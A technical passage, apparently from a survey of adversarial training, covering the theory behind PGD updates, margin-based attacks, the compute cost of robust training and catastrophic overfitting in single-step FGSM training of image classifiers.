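We can check this with the linear classifier from earlier. For a ship, the worst change is $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The derivative of that reduction with respect to a nonzero weight $w_i$ is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If we instead hold $\delta$ fixed and differentiate the reduction $-w \cdot \delta$, we get $-\delta_i$, which also equals $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$.

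Real networks violate two of the conditions. ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, create kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks occupy no volume, so training will almost never land exactly on one. The more serious problem is that PGD finds local peaks, while the theorem applies to the global maximum. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point. This justifies lowering the loss at the example PGD found, but does not rule out higher peaks elsewhere in the box.

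*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers, but this version still assumes a continuously differentiable function, and PGD doesn't measure how far its result is from the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading if the attack stops far below the maximum. The case for the update is therefore mostly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but that training works in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

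### When several inputs are equally bad

Even with a smooth loss and an exact search, a step against the weight gradient at a worst input can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Their result disproves a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived from Danskin's theorem, which stated that a small step against the gradient at any worst input lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero.

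Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a small counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $\theta\delta$, where $\theta$ is the only weight and $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so every $\delta$ is a maximiser. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient with respect to the weight is 1, and training moves $\theta$ below zero. The worst choice is then $\delta = -1$, and the worst-case loss has risen above zero.

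In that example $\theta = 0$ is already the best possible weight, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, a step can help. Let the loss be $3\theta_1\delta + \theta_2$, so the worst-case loss is $3|\theta_1| + \theta_2$, and start at $\theta_1 = 0$. The gradient at $\delta = 1$ is $(3, 1)$. A step of size $\eta$ against it lowers $\theta_2$ by $\eta$ but moves $\theta_1$ to $-3\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises by $8\eta$. The gradient at $\delta = -1$ is $(-3, 1)$, so the two gradients average to $(0, 1)$. A step of size $\eta$ against this average lowers the worst-case loss by $\eta$.

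The original proof shows that moving along the gradient $h$ raises the worst-case loss, then wrongly infers that moving along $-h$ must lower it. The inference holds for a smooth function, but at a kink such as the one in $|\theta|$, moving in either direction can increase the function. This can happen to the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, because a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another.

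Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples, as averaging did in the example. Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near ties seem to be common. Cevher reports that optimised perturbations from different starts stay far apart but have similar losses, as in the restart experiment. Because training steps have a finite size, lowering one peak could easily leave another of nearly equal height as the new maximum. Random starts may reduce this problem by letting later rounds find the other peak.

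The practical gains from DDi have been limited. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which DDi raised robustness faster and more stably than PGD early in training, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. PGD still did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and current theory can't explain why. The criticism of the proof is correct, but PGD remains the standard update.

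Results were less favourable in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which trained text classifiers on film reviews and attacked them with four methods that alter the text. A DDi-trained classifier kept between 39.2% and 66.7% accuracy. When the attacks first rescaled its logits to correct for its extreme overconfidence, accuracy fell to between 18.4% and 31.8%. A classifier trained without adversarial examples did about as well under the corrected attacks. PGD training also lost most of its apparent benefit after this correction.

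### Whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximise

PGD maximises the cross-entropy instead of the classification error, because the error is either 0 or 1 and provides no useful gradient. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Their example, adapted here to ten classes, compares two altered inputs:

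| Input | Probability of correct class | Highest wrong probability | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects A, which is still classified correctly, over B, which is misclassified. Even a perfect search could therefore fail to find an existing adversarial example.

A low enough worst-case loss does guarantee some robustness, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that training on such examples guarantees no improvement. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the true maximum is below 0.69, no allowed change can fool the network. The average worst-case loss divided by 0.69 is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case error rate. An average of 0.2, for example,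 would limit that rate to 29%. Once the average exceeds 0.69, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The calculation also needs the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

In their alternative, the attacker maximises the margin $z_j - z_y$ for each wrong class $j$, which is the amount by which that class's logit exceeds the correct one's. The attacker then keeps the change with the largest margin. If the search is exact, a positive largest margin means that the change fools the network, and a negative one proves that no allowed change can. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen input, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity and the game is not zero-sum. The attack, which they call BETA for "best targeted attack", needs nine searches on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong class.

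Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of either attack, at a budget of 8/255. They tested both the checkpoint that did best on validation data and the last one:

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-40 | BETA, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | Best | 83.71% | 45.91% | 43.64% |
| PGD-10 | Last | 83.21% | 39.45% | 40.21% |
| BETA, ten steps | Best | 85.37% | 45.22% | 44.54% |
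| BETA, ten steps | Last | 85.30% | 45.00% | 44.36% |

For the best PGD-trained checkpoint, BETA found errors that PGD-40 had missed on at least 2.3% of images, so the choice of loss has a small effect. On the last checkpoint, PGD-40 was the slightly stronger attack. The best checkpoints from the two training methods were less than a percentage point apart under BETA. The clearest advantage of BETA training was that robustness hardly fell as training continued, whereas PGD training showed robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images.

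As a test attack, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models. However, the targeted version of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes, did at least as well on all nine. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had also tried the margin-based loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps with this loss, one point more than against PGD-20. The margin objective removes the mismatch between the loss and the error, but the search can still stop at a local peak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument for BETA and leaves its convergence to future work.

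### Why an earlier attempt had failed

Kurakin and colleagues devoted only a few sentences to their own unsuccessful attempt at training on iterative examples, a year earlier, and did not report its settings. Their usual training procedure and iterative attacks differed from those of Mądry and colleagues in several documented ways:

| | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
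| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten classes each |
| Start of the attack | Clean image | Random point in the box |
| Steps at a budget of 8/255 | Ten of 1/255 | Seven of 2/255 |
| Altered images | Half of each batch, with 0.3 times the weight | Every image |
| Budget in training | Random, up to 16/255 | Fixed |

Which of these differences mattered is a matter of conjecture, because neither group changed them one at a time.

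Kurakin and colleagues suspected that their network was too small. Mądry and colleagues provide some support for this, since their smallest MNIST networks learned nothing from PGD examples and gave the same answer for every digit. But width made less difference on CIFAR-10. A residual network with layers a tenth as wide had 43.7% accuracy under PGD-20, only about two points less than the wide one. Size may matter more on ImageNet, where the task is harder.

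The low weight on altered images could also have limited robustness. If the failed attempt used the standard mixture, clean images carried most of the weight, so training favoured clean accuracy over robustness. But Kurakin and colleagues observed a substantial loss of clean accuracy, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The budget is another possible cause, because some of their training images may have been changed by up to 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 limit.

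The two groups may also have judged the loss of clean accuracy differently. One-step training had lowered Kurakin and colleagues' clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than a point, so a drop like the 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 would have looked like a failure to them. This could explain part of their disappointment, but not the lack of robustness.

Reznik and colleagues list four later ImageNet classifiers that became substantially robust with only three PGD steps, so ImageNet itself doesn't prevent multi-step training from working, and the attack doesn't need ten steps. The attacks on those classifiers had a budget of only 4/255, though, so it remains unclear whether the original network could have succeeded under the same conditions.

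## What multi-step training costs in compute, and how the cost was cut

Every additional PGD step requires another pass through the network. In 2017 and 2018, this meant that robust training took days on small images and required large computing clusters on ImageNet. By 2020, researchers had cut the reported training time for CIFAR-10 from 80 hours to six minutes, but only a small part of that reduction came from using an attack that needs less compute.

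### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the network's output and loss for a batch of images, and a backward pass then computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per batch. FGSM training needs two, because it computes one gradient to alter the images and another to update the weights. PGD training with $K$ steps needs $K+1$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of up to 128. One epoch, which is a single run through all the training images, therefore takes this many passes:

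| Training | Passes per batch | Passes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 391 |
| FGSM | 2 | 782 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 3,128 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 4,301 |
| PGD-30 | 31 | 12,121 |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes when it computes gradients for the weights, but only about as much as one when it computes them for the image alone. An ordinary update then takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and an attack step takes the equivalent of two. By this estimate, PGD-7 takes the equivalent of $7 \times 2 + 3 = 17$ forward passes per update, which is 5.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, rather than the eight times found by counting all passes equally.

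The training loss also affects how much compute is needed. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. The attack takes as much compute as 21 forward passes, including one on the clean image. The loss adds two forward passes and a double-size backward pass equivalent to four forward passes. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary update.

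Measured times fall on both sides of these estimates. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and PGD-7 took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On ImageNet, PGD-2 took 3.5 times as long as a method with one pass per batch, compared with the factor of three predicted by the count. Software that computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them loses the saving on attack steps. The count also leaves out the time spent loading images, clipping perturbations and testing the network during training.

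The count is still a good guide to how much training time each extra step adds. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that going from three PGD steps to ten added about 225 minutes per extra step, nearly as long as a whole run of ordinary training (233 minutes).

### "Free" adversarial training

PGD-7 makes eight passes over a batch but updates the weights only once. Shafahi and colleagues used every pass for both purposes. A backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also produce the image gradient at little extra cost, so their algorithm works as follows:

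1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of images.
2. Make one forward-backward pass that computes the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights, move every coordinate of $\delta$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the image gradient's sign, and clip it to the box.
4. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and start from the same $\delta$.

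Replaying each batch $m$ times would make training $m$ times as long, so the number of epochs was divided by $m$. With $m = 8$, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25, and the total number of forward and backward passes stays the same.

This has two drawbacks. The image gradient is computed with the weights from before the update, so the attack is always slightly out of date. Training on the same batch several times in a row can also make the network worse on other data. When Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches without any attack, clean accuracy fell a little at small $m$ and drastically at large $m$.

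Their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With $m = 8$, free training matched the robustness of PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, both its robustness and its clean accuracy were higher than PGD-7's.

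The advantage was smaller on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a 50-layer residual network trained with free adversarial training at $m = 4$ had 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100 after 3,016 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs). The same network trained with PGD-2 reached 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. A 152-layer network trained with the free method reached 36.0%, but took about 2.4 times as long to train as the 50-layer one. That is roughly 30% less time than PGD-2 took on the smaller network, though the larger network is also slower to use after training.

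### Repeating only the first layer

Zhang and colleagues cut the cost of the attack steps themselves. The perturbation enters the network only through its first layer, $f_0$. If $z = f_0(x + \delta)$ is that layer's output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta L = \left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} p, \qquad p = \nabla_z L.$$

Computing $p$ requires a pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO computes $p$ once, holds it fixed and takes $n$ attack steps using the first layer alone. It repeats this $m$ times per batch, then updates the weights once using the sum of the weight gradients from the $m$ full passes. YOPO-5-3, with $m = 5$ and $n = 3$, takes 15 attack steps with five full passes. Free training is the special case $n = 1$, except that it updates the weights after every pass.

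On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, training with YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and gave 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20, while training with PGD-10 took 2,713 minutes and gave 47.04%. Training was 5.7 times faster with YOPO, but only a factor of 2.2 came from cutting the passes per batch from 11 to five. The rest came from a shorter schedule, since Zhang and colleagues trained for 105 epochs with PGD and 40 with YOPO. Together, the two reductions give a factor of 5.8, close to the measured 5.7. They don't report PGD-10 results for 40 epochs, so it's unclear from their table how much of the shorter schedule depends on YOPO.

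The fixed $p$ also becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves. YOPO-3-5 takes the same 15 steps but computes $p$ only three times, and reached 43.04%. Free training later matched YOPO-5-3, reaching 48.03% after Shafahi and colleagues switched to the same network and batch size.

### Random-start FGSM

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps, as plain FGSM training does, but only free training produced networks that resisted PGD. Free training also starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. The two batches contain unrelated images, so the old perturbation should be no better than any other nonzero starting point. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) therefore guessed that free training worked because it started from a nonzero perturbation.

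Their algorithm makes two passes per batch:

1. Draw every coordinate of $\delta$ uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the image gradient at $x + \delta$, and move every coordinate of $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip $\delta$ to the box.
4. Compute the weight gradient at $x + \delta$ and update the weights.

They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts. Every run in this table used the same techniques for faster training:

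| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

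The run with a zero start ended at 0.00% because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks. Starting from the leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from a random one, which supports the guess about free training.

The step size determines how much of the randomness remains after clipping. With a step of 16/255, a coordinate that starts anywhere between −8 and 8 moves at least to the edge of the box, so clipping leaves every coordinate at −8 or 8 and training never uses the values in between. With a step of 10/255, about 62% of the coordinates end on the edge and the others end inside.

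This also helps explain why the similar R+FGSM method of Tramèr and colleagues had failed. That method leaves every coordinate at $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$, so it also skips the points in between. Wong and colleagues compared R+FGSM with a uniform start on MNIST, over ten runs each. R+FGSM averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others collapsed. A uniform start averaged 72.9% with the original half-size step and 86.2% with a full step, and the full-step runs varied by less than a point.

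Wang and Zhang had also used random starts in FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues then went further by isolating the effects of the starting point and step size, testing the result with a stronger attack and showing how quickly such training could run.

"Fast is better than free" concludes that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training, but its results support a weaker claim. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network. PGD-7 with the same network and accelerations as FGSM was 4.6 points more robust, but training took 5.7 times as long. The two methods were closer on MNIST. At a budget of 0.1, an exact solver confirmed robust accuracy of 96.8% for an FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one, so gradient masking can't explain the result at that budget. The solver could not handle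 the budget of 0.3 used in training.

### From 80 hours to six minutes

Wong and colleagues compared their six-minute run with the 80 hours needed for the PGD-7 training of Mądry and colleagues. They measured the time each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, accelerated | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
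| Free, accelerated | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, accelerated | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Total training time fell by a factor of about 780. Most of this speedup came from changes other than the attack, which made PGD-7 itself 284 times faster. Switching from accelerated PGD-7 to accelerated FGSM made training only another 2.8 times faster. This nearly matches the difference in passes, since ten epochs of PGD-7 at eight passes per batch require 2.7 times as many passes as 15 epochs of FGSM at two.

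The accelerations came from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and cheap training. One is a cyclic schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The rate rises steadily from zero to a high maximum and then falls back to zero. With this schedule, PGD training reached the target in 10 epochs, whereas the original code ran for 205. Free training gained less and still needed 80 epochs, counting each replay of a batch separately.

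The time per epoch of PGD-7 also fell by a factor of 14. Part of this speedup came from mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and is fastest on GPUs with circuits built for it. But on ImageNet, mixed precision shortened FGSM training only from 14.6 to 12.1 hours. If the effect was similar on CIFAR-10, most of the speedup must have come from replacing the wide residual network with a much smaller one.

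Faster GPUs don't explain the gap, because Wong and colleagues timed the original PGD-7 code on their own hardware. Differences between machines were comparatively minor. Free training took 785 minutes according to Shafahi and colleagues and 674 minutes when Wong and colleagues reran the published code.

The 45% target also favours the one-step method, because PGD-7 exceeded 50% with more epochs and none of the FGSM runs came close to that.

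On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer network with FGSM in 12 hours on four GPUs, while free training took 52 hours. They also saved time by starting with smaller images and enlarging them as training progressed. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, both methods reached about 43% robust accuracy. At 4/255, FGSM reached 30.2% and free training 31.1%, but FGSM's clean accuracy was five points lower.

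### Large robust training runs

Before these shortcuts, multi-step training on ImageNet required a cluster. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained with PGD-30 for 110 epochs on 128 GPUs. This took about 38 hours (roughly 4,900 GPU-hours) for a 101-layer residual network and 52 hours (roughly 6,700 GPU-hours) for a 152-layer one. Each epoch requires 31 passes for each of the 1.28 million images, so a run processes images about 4.4 billion times, and 97% of those passes are for the attack.

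Kurakin and colleagues had tried training with iterative examples and failed. Xie and colleagues used a budget of 16/256, close to the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had used, and trained only on altered images. Their 152-layer network kept 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack, so a large budget doesn't by itself make multi-step training fail on ImageNet. These attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, though, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error. Accuracy also fell as the attack took more steps, from 55.7% after ten steps to 42.6% after 2,000 in a version with extra layers to remove noise inside the network.

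More recent runs use far more data and fewer attack steps. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a robust version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips, and had three stages:

| Image size in pixels | Images processed | Attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | PGD-2 | 4/255 |
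| 224 × 224 | 512 million | PGD-3 | 4/255 |
| 336 × 336 | 128 million | PGD-4 | 8/255 |

By the $K+1$ count, this comes to 18 billion image passes, compared with 5.8 billion for ordinary training on the same images. If the compute per pass is proportional to the number of pixels, robust training took about 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary training would have. With PGD-30, it would have taken 31 times as much. The finished model correctly classified 60.0% of a sample of ImageNet images under strong attacks at 4/255, without any training on ImageNet's own labels. Earlier robust versions of CLIP avoided this extra compute by adapting a finished model on ImageNet alone, and the best of those in the comparison reached 42.5%.

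Training runs are now very large even on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train and used 300 million artificially generated images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) reports that filtering images before they enter the network gave a result 0.6 points better than the previous best. The model was about half the size of the previous best and trained for about a third as many epochs. Across several model sizes, the filtered networks needed 15% to 50% as much training computation as comparable models.

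## Catastrophic overfitting: the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

A model in single-step training can do well for many epochs and then lose all resistance to multi-step attacks within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, and it explains why their zero-start FGSM run ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Later studies tracked the collapse epoch by epoch and then batch by batch, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

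### The collapse of one network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an 18-layer residual network through 30 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. At first, FGSM did its job. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so one step solved the inner maximisation about as well as many. Around epoch 23, this changed within a single epoch:

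| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, doubled, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring only that attack. A collapse is also hard to detect from clean accuracy, which usually holds steady or rises during one.

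Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. In the same setting, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. With the random start of Wong and colleagues, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, but at larger budgets than plain FGSM. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this run with other random seeds.

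Longer training also risks collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) started 25 runs of random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10, each planned for 100 epochs, and all of them collapsed by epoch 70.

Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy seen in PGD training, is a separate problem that can remain after catastrophic overfitting is prevented. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that kept the gradients aligned, FGSM training ran for 200 epochs without collapsing, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when training lasted more than 30 epochs.

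### Gradient alignment

To measure how well the gradient at an image predicts the gradient elsewhere in the box, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

Each coordinate of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the average is over images and random points. The result is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way. It doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. It can also miss bends in the loss that random points rarely reach, so high alignment doesn't guarantee that FGSM finds the worst input.

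The untrained network had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any budget, and close to 1 when the budget is small. FGSM training therefore starts with well-aligned gradients, which helps explain its early success. Training makes the network strongly nonlinear around the images only later.

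### How a single filter can destroy local linearity

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels. They trained the network with FGSM at 10/255, and its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. By then, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise.

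A simple Laplace filter multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the pixels above, below, left and right of it, so its output is zero in an evenly coloured patch. If the network then adds a bias of −0.02 and applies a ReLU, the ReLU stays off because its input is negative. Adding random noise of up to 10/255 to every pixel makes the filter's output vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10, which switches the ReLU on in roughly four out of ten such patches. But the same noise typically changes the output of a filter that averages the central pixel and its eight neighbours by less than 0.01, so in a patch with a brightness of 0.5 that filter's ReLU stays on.

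Switching matters because a ReLU contributes to the gradient only when it is on. In a network with a single filter and equal outgoing weights, the alignment between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $a$ is the number of patches with an active ReLU in the clean image, $b$ is the number in the noisy image, and $c$ is the number active in both. If 10 of 1,000 patches are active in the clean image, 400 are active in the noisy one and 8 are active in both, the alignment is only 0.13. If noise switches nothing on or off, it is 1.

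After the collapse, the alignment in the trained four-filter network was 0.08. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero, the alignment rose to 0.71, its level before the collapse. This is strong evidence that the filter caused the nonlinearity. But they could not find individual filters with the same effect in deep networks, so the mechanism there may involve many weights at once.

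### From one batch to the next

An epoch of CIFAR-10 training contains almost 400 batches, so measurements taken once per epoch hide most of the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer residual network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In the 100 batches between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, the network changed as follows:

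| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

When Pan repeated the experiment with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the steep fall in robustness took only 75 batches.

Gradients and attack directions become less aligned before robustness drops. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and only then did accuracy under PGD-10 drop. *SORA* reports a shorter gap of about 50 batches. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. PertAlign, a related measure that compares the gradient used to make the adversarial example with the gradient at that example, fell at the same time as gradient alignment. The backward pass that updates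 the weights can supply the second gradient, so tracking PertAlign takes almost no extra computation.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an FGSM training run in which a multi-step attack made smaller changes to the input as the network collapsed, probably because successive gradients no longer pointed in similar directions. The changes made by a two-step attack also shrank, even though that attack fooled the network only 16% of the time.

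Testing with too few attack steps can hide the collapse completely and even make training appear to be going unusually well. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10.

Some images also lose their robustness earlier than others. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those initially robust lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have a smaller margin between the correct class's logit and the next highest. A second, independently trained network lost its robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

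Some networks recover from catastrophic overfitting. When Li and colleagues measured robustness every ten batches, they found that a run with apparently stable robustness had collapsed and recovered within a few batches. They concluded that random starts work largely by helping the network recover. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness on a validation set suddenly dropped. Robustness returned each time. A collapsed network therefore seems to retain much of what it learned when it was robust, unlike a network that never had adversarial training.

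### Overfitting to one step length

A collapsed network can resist a large FGSM step but fail against a smaller one. *SORA* tested a network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which move the image in the opposite direction. Accuracy was unexpectedly high for steps of 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 and −6/255. *SORA* calls this Epsilon Overfitting, because the network is accurate only at particular perturbation sizes.

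Earlier work called this pattern decision boundary distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) treats the distortion as an effect of the collapse, while *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews a proposal that it is the cause. The loss rises and then falls along the FGSM step, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The errors at −6/255 show that the loss surface also bends on the other side of the image, where a linear loss would only decrease.

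*SORA* attributes the pattern to training with large steps of fixed length, which reward the network for lowering the loss in the narrow regions where those steps end. This explanation is plausible, but varying the step length doesn't always prevent the problem. Kurakin and colleagues varied the budget from image to image, and their step l.l. network still had almost no resistance to iterative attacks.

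Training on full-length changes is not harmful in itself either. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by providing examples inside the box as well as at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD example to a corner before training on it. The resulting networks averaged 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training on corners is safe if the attack finds effective ones, which a single step can no longer do once the gradients become misaligned.

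### Curvature and the size of the change

The most direct explanation of the collapse is that the loss becomes too curved for FGSM's linear approximation. For a smooth loss, the error of that approximation is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Doubling the length of $\delta$ makes this error four times as large.

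Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts help mainly by making the change shorter. With a random start and a step of size $\alpha$, clipping leaves each coordinate with a root-mean-square change of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

With random starts, a budget of 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, the typical change per coordinate is about 7.1/255, while plain FGSM changes every coordinate by 8/255. Plain FGSM was therefore tested with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. When training stopped before any collapse, this gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. The full step of 8/255 gave only 36.35%.

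*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) provides further support. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, larger steps made the collapse more likely, and images with small gradients made it less likely. But length can't be the whole explanation, because de Jorge and colleagues later prevented the collapse with perturbations larger than FGSM's.

Curvature is still the best-supported explanation of how the attack fails. The gradients deteriorate before robustness does, removing the Laplace-like filter restores gradient alignment, and penalizing misalignment prevents the collapse. But curvature doesn't explain why training produces such a curved loss.

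### Label-related features in the images

One possible reason is that the network must combine different kinds of features to become robust. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested this by adding a pattern for the correct class to every CIFAR-10 image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

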